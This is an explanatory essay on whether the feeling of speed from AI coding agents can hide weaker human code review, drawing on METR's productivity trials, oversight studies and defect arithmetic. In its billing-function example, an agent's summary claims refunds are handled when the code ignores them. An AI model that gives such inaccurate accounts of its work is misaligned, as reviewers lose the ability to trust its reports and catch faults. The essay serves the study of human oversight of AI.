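# Can perceived speedups from AI assistance hide a decline in the quality of human oversight?

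## What speedup, code review and human oversight mean

A hypothetical software developer used to add about ten changes a week to her company's shared code. She now adds thirty, most of them written by an AI system. She describes what she wants, looks over the result, sees that the tests have passed and merges the change (makes it part of the shared code). She would say that AI has made her three times as fast and that she still knows what goes into the product. She may be right about both, but nobody has timed her or compared how closely she reads thirty changes with how closely she used to read ten.

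The question is whether her sense of speed could keep her, and the people who rely on her, from noticing that her code review has got worse. Her speedup might be imaginary, since the changes may have become smaller or she may be spending longer hours steering the AI and fixing its mistakes. Or the speedup might be real but come partly from skipping checks she used to do. People often confuse these two cases, though timing her work would show no speedup in the first and a real one in the second.

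### From suggested lines to coding agents

Early AI programming tools suggested the next line or two of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. With chatbots, a developer could ask for a short piece of code and paste it into a file. A *coding agent* is an AI system that, given a goal, plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that the company's staff used chatbots from 2023 and agents that could edit whole files from 2025. They now use agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

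Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of AI about how they supervise it. One said that using AI used to mean copying and pasting back and forth, whereas with an agent "you ask it one shot and it does it." Anthropic reports that people who use its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly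 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). These figures depend on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

None of these percentages measures how many of those lines a person has read. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a newer figure that comes a little closer. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher,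 Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### The path of a change

Suppose the developer wants a function that adds up what a customer owes. She types a request in ordinary English. The agent reads the existing code, makes a plan, edits the files, runs the result and fixes whatever failed, perhaps many times. When it stops, she can read the new code, try it out, or do neither.

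She or the agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code, which others can review before anyone merges it. It normally includes a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Automated tests also run at this point. Each test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the correct answer, so the tests cover only the cases that a person or agent thought to include. A *silent defect* is a fault in work that looks complete and passes the visible tests.

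The next step is *code review*, in which someone other than the author reads the proposed change and questions it. The reviewer may request revisions, which repeat the cycle, before eventually approving the change. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The approved change is then merged and eventually reaches users. A fault that review misses and that reaches users is called an *escaped defect*.

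People have two chances to catch a mistake: when the developer checks the agent's code and when a colleague reviews the pull request. Agents have changed the developer's check more than the colleague's. A developer who writes a function by hand mostly understands it by the time it is finished. One who asked an agent to write it may be seeing the code for the first time, much like the reviewer. If she skims it because she expects the reviewer to be careful, the reviewer may assume that she has already read it carefully.

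*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to the formal, in-person inspections of the 1970s. Pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together, followed in the 1990s and 2000s. As teams spread across the world, discussion moved into software tools that let people comment at different times. Besides catching bugs, review has always helped teams keep a shared understanding of their code. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. That is not much time to absorb a tripling of changes, and 47% of the developers expected to spend more in five years. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck there.

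### Why most of the evidence comes from software

Programmers leave records of nearly everything they do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of AI's effects on companies, draws on 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code activity, task-tracker entries and calendar appointments. Comparable data on how closely lawyers read drafts would be hard to assemble. However, the logs show when a reviewer approved code but not whether the reviewer had read it, which is a serious gap for a question about oversight.

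Experiments can fill some of that gap, because code is unusually easy to mark right or wrong. A researcher can plant a fault, have someone check the work, and then run the finished program to see whether the fault remains. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for their experiment partly for this reason. An essay or a business plan can't be tested this way, so findings from software may not fully apply to other work. Checking may be harder when there is nothing to run.

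Code review also matters here because AI companies build AI through this same process of requests, pull requests and reviews. A fault that their reviewers miss may end up in the code that trains a new model or the code that tests whether the model is safe. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that gets into a trained model is costly to remove, because the company has to retrain the model, and that it may not be detectable at all.

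### Speed and value

*Perceived speedup* is how much faster people believe AI makes them, which researchers can learn by asking them. *Measured speedup* is the difference in time or output found by comparing work with and without AI, or with different AI models. Ideally, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, because people who choose for themselves will use it on the tasks that suit it. People can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down, as developers did in a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

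Even a well-measured speedup may not bring an equal gain in value. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold rise would imply for a researcher's whole output, given that coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic models, coding agents alone would more than double that output. Kwa had to assume that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. This is a natural starting assumption, but it would fail if people had stopped checking the code properly.

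Chen and Stratton see a similar gap between speed and value in company records. Coding productivity rises with AI, but the gains do not fully carry through to finished software.

People also take on different tasks because AI has made them quicker to do, which is called *task substitution*. The time saved per task then overstates the value gained. Suppose a clean-up job would take eight hours by hand, takes one hour with an agent, and is worth about two hours of effort. The agent saves seven hours compared with doing the job by hand, but without the agent nobody would have done it. The true gain is about one hour, which is the two hours the job is worth minus the hour spent on it.

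In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic lists the fixes among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so although they may well have been worth having, they did not save the company four years of an engineer's salary.

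### Three measures of oversight

"Oversight" is a looser word than "speedup", and a good deal of confusion comes from using it for several things at once. Dissanayake and colleagues, who measured three dimensions of it in an experiment, separate them as follows:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully people think they checked. The researchers asked participants to rate their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
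- *Behavioral oversight* is what checking they visibly did, such as inspecting the code, going back to the requirements, running the program on inputs of their own or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the fault. The answer is yes or no.

One of their programming tasks shows how a person can feel confident and run several checks without overseeing the work effectively. The agent had to write a function that keeps a running total of a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The faulty version passed the visible checks but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant might rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to double-check its work and try a cancelled charge, all without finding an error. She might then rate her confidence as 5, and a log would show three separate checks, but her effective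 oversight would be nil because none of those checks involved a refund. Testing an approved charge of $40 followed by a $40 refund would have exposed the fault, since the balance should be zero and the faulty code would have returned $40.

A log can also contain very little even when oversight works. Someone else might sit reading for several minutes, then notice the missing subtraction and add it.

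Researchers can measure effective oversight in an experiment because they planted the fault and know where it is. In ordinary work, nobody knows where the faults are. A company can measure perceived oversight by surveying its developers and behavioral oversight by counting comments and approvals. It learns about effective oversight late and only in part, when a missed defect breaks something and somebody traces the cause. Oversight could therefore plausibly decline for some time without anyone noticing.

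Dissanayake and colleagues describe good oversight as recognizing when a closer look is necessary and taking it at the right moment. This doesn't require reading every line, and they accept that checking every action of a capable agent would be wasteful. If the agent really has become more reliable, it makes sense to check it less.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two ways people get this wrong. *Automation complacency* is a lapse of attention in which people monitor a machine less because it has usually been right. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Automation bias* is an error of judgment in which people follow a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, and it can occur the first time they use a tool. With the billing function, a complacent reviewer never opens the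 code, because the last forty changes were fine. A biased reviewer opens it and wonders where the refunds went, but drops the question after reading in the agent's summary that the function handles refunds. Getting people to look more often might help the complacent reviewer, but it would do little for the biased one, who was already looking.

The quality of human review also matters when a *safety case* relies on it as a safeguard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If it relies on human review, it depends on reviewers catching faults in practice, and a record that the review took place is not enough to show that they do.

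The evidence in such arguments can be weak. In the part of a February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI research and development, Anthropic based its case for low risk partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions, which it had seen in its own earlier research.

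## How skipped checking can show up as saved time

The worry that a feeling of speed hides careless review combines four claims:

1. People overestimate how much time AI saves them.
2. They check its work less well than they used to check work, or less well as time goes on.
3. The weaker checking lets more harm through.
4. Their sense of speed keeps them from noticing that their checking has got worse.

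Any of these can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Two studies that compared estimated with measured times found that people overestimated how much time AI saved them. In METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), AI slowed developers down. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error on small tasks, such as sums and short summaries. One group predicted that a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds when other people did the tasks. The predictions for unaided work were about right. Almost all of the error was in the predictions for work with AI, which people expected to take 43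 seconds but which took 86.

None of this shows that anyone checked carelessly. In a closely related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) excluded wrong and low-effort answers before comparing times. This removed 4.0% of the answers from people using AI and 6.3% from people working alone. People misjudged the time even though the remaining work was fine.

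To show that checking has got worse, researchers would need to plant faults of equal difficulty and compare how many of them people catch with and without AI, or early and late in their experience with it. Counting comments or minutes would measure only behavioral oversight. To show harm, researchers would need to count the faults that reach users and judge how serious they are. Weaker checking may do no damage if there are fewer faults to find, and damage can grow even when checking stays equally good if people make more changes.

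The claim that a sense of speed hides the decline is the hardest to test. Researchers might give half of a group of developers accurate timings of their own work and leave the other half with only their impressions of how long it took. Everyone would then review code with planted faults and rate how well they had checked it. If both halves misjudged their checking equally, the sense of speed would not be hiding the decline.

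People may also know that they are skimming. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said of busy times, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Only the second remark fits the idea that people fail to notice their skimming.

### Where the saved hours come from

Suppose a developer has a task that needs seven hours of writing and three hours of checking, and AI halves the writing time. If she checks as carefully as before, the task takes 6.5 hours instead of 10, and she is about 1.5 times as fast. If she also cuts her checking to one hour, the task takes 4.5 hours and she is 2.2 times as fast. Two of the 5.5 hours she saves then come from checking less.

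Timed from start to finish, the task takes 4.5 hours. The total would be the same if AI had cut the writing to 1.5 hours and she had done all three hours of checking. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to time the checking separately and preferably find out whether it still caught errors.

In this example the speedup is real, but part of it comes from skipped checks. Skipped checks can also make AI seem to save writing time when it doesn't. Suppose she spends seven hours prompting, waiting and fixing, as long as the writing would have taken without AI. With one hour of checking the task takes eight hours, which is 1.25 times as fast as before, and the entire gain comes from checking less. She would naturally credit the AI. Now suppose that working with the agent takes nine hours. The total is back to ten, so a trial would find no speedup even though her checking had fallen by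 two thirds. A finding that AI saves no time therefore doesn't show that oversight has been maintained.

Three hours of checking may also achieve less than it used to. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how coding agents affect review. A common complaint was that an agent's code comes without the reasoning behind it, so a reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does that. If checking to the old standard now takes four hours, the fair total is 7.5 hours and the speedup is only about 1.3. The theory is based on developers' public writing, which is a good source of explanations but doesn't reliably show how large the effects are.

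The same ambiguity affects figures for whole teams. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a team can complete more reviews because its reviewers have become more experienced, because they review less thoroughly, or because automated review has replaced some of the human work. The number of changes merged per week would rise in all three cases.

There is some experimental evidence that poor checking looks like speed. In a programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught and fixed a silent defect, and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A manager who saw only the times would have judged the failures to be the more efficient work. Part of the extra five minutes went on fixing the defect, so the difference overstates the extra time spent looking for it.

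### Counting the faults that escape

Whether less checking does harm depends on how many faults there are to catch. The number that get past review is:

escaped defects = changes × fault rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes, 10% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones. Of the 10 faulty changes, three get through review. The team then adopts an agent and makes 300 changes. Only 5% are faulty, but reviewers now catch 50% of those, so of the 15 faulty changes, 7.5 get through on average.

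The team could truthfully report that its quality had improved, since escaped defects fell from 3 to 2.5 per 100 merged changes. But its users would encounter more than twice as many faults, because the team merged so many more changes. The table varies these invented numbers.

| Situation | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Escaped defects | Escaped per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 10% | 70% | 3 | 3 |
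| More changes, weaker review | 300 | 5% | 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| More changes, review as good as before | 300 | 5% | 70% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| No extra changes, weaker review | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Much more reliable agent, weaker review | 300 | 1% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Extremely reliable agent, no review | 300 | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If review had stayed as good as before, 4.5 faults would have escaped, so weaker review accounts for three of the 7.5. To bring the total back down to three, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the faults, which is better than they managed when they had a third as much to read. If they still caught only half, the agent's fault rate would have to fall to 2%. At any lower rate, the team would let fewer faults through than it used to, despite checking less well. In the last row, the team doesn't check at all, and its users are still better off than they were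 at the start.

The formula treats all faults as equally bad and equally easy to find, but they differ in both respects. As agents improve, their obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving mainly subtle ones. Many of the developers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection worry about faults in code that looks polished. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of faults even if they worked as hard as ever, so a fair test of their checking needs faults of constant difficulty.

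Checking takes time, so how much of it is worthwhile depends on how severe the faults are. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and two extra hours of checking per change would raise the share of faults caught from 50% to 70%. Over 100 changes, the team would spend 200 extra hours to catch, on average, one more fault. That is far too long if the fault is a misaligned button, but it may be worthwhile if the fault is in the code that tests whether a new AI model is safe.

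The person who decides how much to check may not be the one harmed by a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output. More effort raises the chance of catching an error, but with diminishing returns, so at some point further checking is no longer worth it to the worker. Having AI available can't make the worker worse off by the worker's own standards, because the worker can always decline to use it. But it can make the employer worse off, unless the two have the same stakes in success and failure. If a fault would cost the company $10,000 but only give the developer an awkward afternoon, she could judge everything correctly and still stop checking too early for the company's good.

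### Three reasons people might check less

Suppose logs show that reviewers now spend less time on each change. There are at least three explanations, and they predict different things.

*Justified reduction* means checking less because the AI's work has in fact become more reliable. If this is the reason, checking should fall mainly where the fault rate has fallen. The developer might skim routine changes to a settings page but keep reading billing code line by line. Escaped defects per change should not rise, and she should return to reading closely once she sees evidence that a new version of the agent is worse.

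*Habituation* occurs when reviewers check less because repeated approval has become routine, regardless of how reliable the work is. It depends on how many changes a reviewer has already approved. She would likely check her two-hundredth change less closely than her tenth, even if the agent were no better and her workload no heavier. A colleague new to reviewing the same agent's code would likely be more careful than she is. Automation complacency can produce this pattern.

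*Dilution* is the same total checking spread over more output. If a team has 50 hours a week for review, 100 changes get 30 minutes each and 300 changes get 10 minutes each. This can happen without anyone becoming complacent. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available." In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model around this limit on human attention. They note that a person who can judge one agent's output may still be unable to keep up with a hundred agents at once.

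If dilution is the cause, total review time should stay about the same as the number of changes grows, leaving less time for each change. Reviewers should also pay less attention to human-written code in the same queue. A quiet week is a useful test, because careful reading should return when the queue shrinks if the cause is dilution, but not if it is habituation.

All three may be happening in the same team, and they are hard to tell apart without knowing how good the code was. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compare similar explanations for changes in public review records. They argue that reviewers whose trust was rational would approve more code changes but inspect them as deeply as before, so a fall in comments suggests habituation. This seems too strict, because someone who rightly expects fewer faults has a reason to look less hard, and better code gives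 a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers accept that some of the reduction may be rational, and that they had no direct measure of code quality.

The records also conflict. Yu, Jia and colleagues found that repeat reviewers approved more often and left fewer comments over time, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written changes merged with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026.

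### Why reviewers seldom hear about their misses

A developer who skips two hours of checking saves the time immediately. If she misses a fault, the consequences may come months later, and probably to somebody else. Suppose the billing function ignores refunds. Months later, a customer complains, a support worker corrects the balance by hand, and another engineer eventually repairs the code without asking who approved it. If the customer never looks at the balance, the fault might not be discovered at all.

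Even when some reports get back to her, they are too few to learn much from. Suppose she merges 30 changes a week and 5% are faulty. Over twelve weeks, about five faults escape if she and her reviewer together catch 70% of them, and nine escape if they catch only 50%. If she hears of one in ten escaped faults, she can expect to hear of about 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, a difference too small for her to detect in a single quarter. Even with the weaker checking, she would have roughly a 40% chance of hearing of none.

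Checking less can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. The reviewer learns of a fault mostly by catching it, so the fault rate she sees is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share she catches. If the true rate is 5%, she sees a rate of 3.5% when she catches 70% of faults, 2.5% when she catches 50%, and 1% when she catches 20%. The agent has not improved, but the lower rate seems to justify checking even less, so she might not be able to tell habituation from a justified reduction in checking.

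Her employer may not notice either. Catalini and colleagues draw on an older result in economics, that workers neglect the parts of their job that are hard to measure when employers reward the parts that are easy to measure. Careful reading is harder to measure than the number of merged changes. Their model predicts that measured activity will rise while hidden problems accumulate, partly because companies that release unverified work keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice is an open question.

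These reasons for weak feedback would apply even to someone with an accurate idea of her own speed. Her sense of speed makes matters worse only if it affects how she explains what she sees. She might treat all 5.5 saved hours as evidence of how good the agent is, including the two she saved by not checking it. She might also confuse less effort with less time. In the experiments with small tasks, AI lowered people's ratings of their effort even where it saved no time, and the researchers suggest that this may be why people expected it to be so fast. Skipping a check reduces both effort and time, so it would add to the impression of speed.

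Experience with AI did not correct the error in those experiments. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think it was faster. The experiment was one short session of trivial tasks, and the researchers measured time and effort but not whether participants checked the AI's work. The results suggest that using AI can strengthen the mistaken belief that it is faster, but not that this belief makes people worse at noticing what they have missed.

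## Randomized trials of how fast people work with AI

Researchers have studied how AI changes working developers' speed through randomized trials, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. In the first of these trials, programmers worked much faster with AI. In METR's more realistic trial of early 2025, AI slowed developers down. Since then, researchers have struggled to find developers who will work without it.

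### Early trials that found large gains

In *The impact of AI on developer productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to build a very basic web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types, finished 56% faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues measured a 21% gain in speed in a trial inside a company, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). The researchers set the tasks in both trials, which makes the times easy to compare.

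But the tasks were artificial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's paper on its own trial, notes that the web server was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the code in the AI's training data. The developers could also see the tests their server had to pass, so some may have saved time by stopping once it passed, without reading the code through.

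Other researchers ran experiments on people's ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments and found that developers with AI completed 26% more tasks (*The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work*, 2025). Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues found that output, measured in lines of code, rose 55% (*Generative AI and labour productivity*, 2024).

These experiments were more realistic, but the researchers had not fixed in advance what counted as a unit of work. A developer who splits one large pull request into three triples her count without doing more work, and AI may write forty lines where a person would write twenty. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, mentions a bias in the other direction. Developers in field experiments often don't use the tool they are assigned, so comparing the two groups can understate what the tool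 does for people who use it.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR tried to avoid both weaknesses by timing real tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. Developers recorded their screens, noted how long they spent and submitted the results to their projects as usual. When AI was allowed, they could choose whether to use it. They mostly used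 Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

The developers predicted, on average, that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by about 20%. METR estimates that AI actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers a 38% reduction.

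The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to no effect, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect, because the 20% saving they perceived lies far outside the interval.

METR had to correct for some bad luck in the coin flips. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they had also turned out slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take by hand. METR therefore fitted this equation:

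log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 if not, and the last term adjusts for task difficulty. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase.

The developers recorded their own times, which contradicted their belief that AI had sped them up. METR compared these records with the lengths of the screen recordings and got almost the same slowdown, 24% from the records and 25% from the recordings. So the developers knew roughly how long they had spent on a task, but not how long it would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse, because they did each task only once.

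Tasks that they forecast would take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third. But they were far too optimistic about how much AI would help on average.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

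METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. It warns against relying much on any one of them, because splitting 246 tasks into small groups leaves few tasks in each.

One of the five is the misperception itself. A developer who noticed that AI was slowing her down could have stopped using it before losing much time. These developers kept using it, probably in part because they believed it was helping.

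The other four factors concern the work and the tools. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and one developer described the AI editing "random other parts of the file." Much of what a contributor needed to know was also not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work.

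Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and they often spent time reading, testing or changing suggestions they then rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the code by hand.

METR ruled out some less interesting explanations for the result. The developers were mostly using the best models then available. Only three of the 54 recordings METR examined showed them using AI when it was forbidden. The result also did not depend on the few tasks that developers failed to finish.

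It is less clear whether practice would have helped. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. But after METR published the paper, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

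The developers may also have given up some speed for comfort. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort," and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. This is consistent with the experiments on small tasks, where AI reduced effort even when it saved no time.

### How carefully the developers checked

This trial shows little sign that a false sense of speed made developers careless, although it is a natural place to look for that effect. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. All of them said they had to modify its code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They also rejected more than half of what the AI offered.

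The statement about reading every line measures only perceived oversight. In METR's 44 recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which would be 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Whether that is enough would depend on the length of the change. One developer admitted that he "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI.

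METR checked the quality of the finished work because careless use of AI might have explained the slowdown. Developers who submitted worse code would have had to spend longer fixing it after a colleague's review. On average, developers spent 15 minutes on these fixes when AI was allowed and nine minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the six-minute difference was real, it would explain only about a quarter of the slowdown, since a 19% increase on a two-hour task is about 23 minutes. METR also examined the pull requests, and those from tasks with AI allowed did not appear to be worse.

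This is mildly reassuring, but time spent on fixes goes up only if the colleague reviewing the code finds something to fix. A reviewer who had worked with the developer for years might have trusted a pull request that deserved more scrutiny, and any fault they missed would have added no time. METR considered mistakes rare in the merged code because the projects had high standards, but it did not count the faults that got through.

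The trial is therefore good evidence for the first of the four claims, that people overestimate how much time AI saves them, but hardly any for the second. These developers wrongly believed they were faster, but as far as anyone can tell, they still checked the AI's work. They had strong reasons to check it, because the AI was often visibly wrong and their reputations in the project depended on the quality of what they submitted. Today's agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so their users get fewer reminders to be careful.

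### The follow-up and the loss of a comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using coding agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

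More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks they chose. So those who expected the most from AI were the least likely to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

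Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with an agent. All eleven would take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

However, 45% may overestimate what AI is worth to her if she now chooses different tasks because of it. Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit the agents, and a later survey by METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately.

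Some developers were also less likely to finish the remaining tasks if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. If people abandon the hardest tasks, work without AI will look faster than it is. Timing the work with AI had also become difficult, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. If an agent spends an hour fixing a bug while its user answers email, that could count as an hour of work on the bug or as a few minutes.

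METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This seems likely given how much the agents had improved, but METR based its belief on conversations with participants, and its first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. The refusals are better evidence, since people were turning down money, but they might show only that working without AI had become unpleasant. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is both slower and less comfortable, and it is hard to tell how much each consideration contributed to the refusals.

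Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, including the code itself and how much documentation and testing they chose to add. METR does not say which version was better. If the work done with AI had more tests, the time saved understates the benefit. If it had worse code, some of the time was saved by doing a worse job. Randomly assigning the tasks can't settle this, because the finished work differed even though the task descriptions were the same.

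The refusals may matter more to the question of oversight than the uncertain estimates do. People who won't work without AI plausibly also delegate the most to it, and perhaps read the least of what it writes. A trial that loses them will tend to reflect the habits of more cautious users.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the benefit shrinks or reverses on mature projects. That could explain why developers were faster on the web server, which was new code, and slower in METR's first trial, which used mature projects. METR's follow-up fits less well, because the new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence against the conjecture, and Michels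 and colleagues say that no study they reviewed was designed to test it.

### Comparing one AI model with another

If few developers will work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work for the same task, making a script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further for a particular purpose.

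Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The design avoids several of the problems in the follow-up because participants could not hold back tasks and did not have to give up AI. It also counts only active human time, so what people did while the AI was working matters less.

No group in the pilot worked without AI, so the result can't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than by hand. If people work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as by hand, they would work about 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, the figure for Fable 5 would be 1.8 times. The result is equally compatible with both. The pilot also involved only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success, and a faster script can still contain a fault that its running time doesn't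 reveal.

Hua compared models in everyday work using a 19-day loss of access to Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access on June 12, 2026, and most of the model's users switched to Opus 4.8. This wasn't a randomized trial, but the users didn't choose when to lose the model. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub with 8,908 developers who had never used the model. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

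Differences between the two studies may explain why this result doesn't match METR's figure of 1.8. They used different older models for comparison, and Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6. The tasks also differed. METR set one demanding problem, whereas Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. Hua's measure also had little room to improve, because developers were already getting more than 90% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out. Nor does it capture time saved on a task, since a task that takes half as long still produces one merged pull request. If developers had used that time to open more pull requests, the weekly count should have gone up. But among developers who switched to newer models in six other upgrades, Hua found a rise of only 2.4%, which could have been due to chance.

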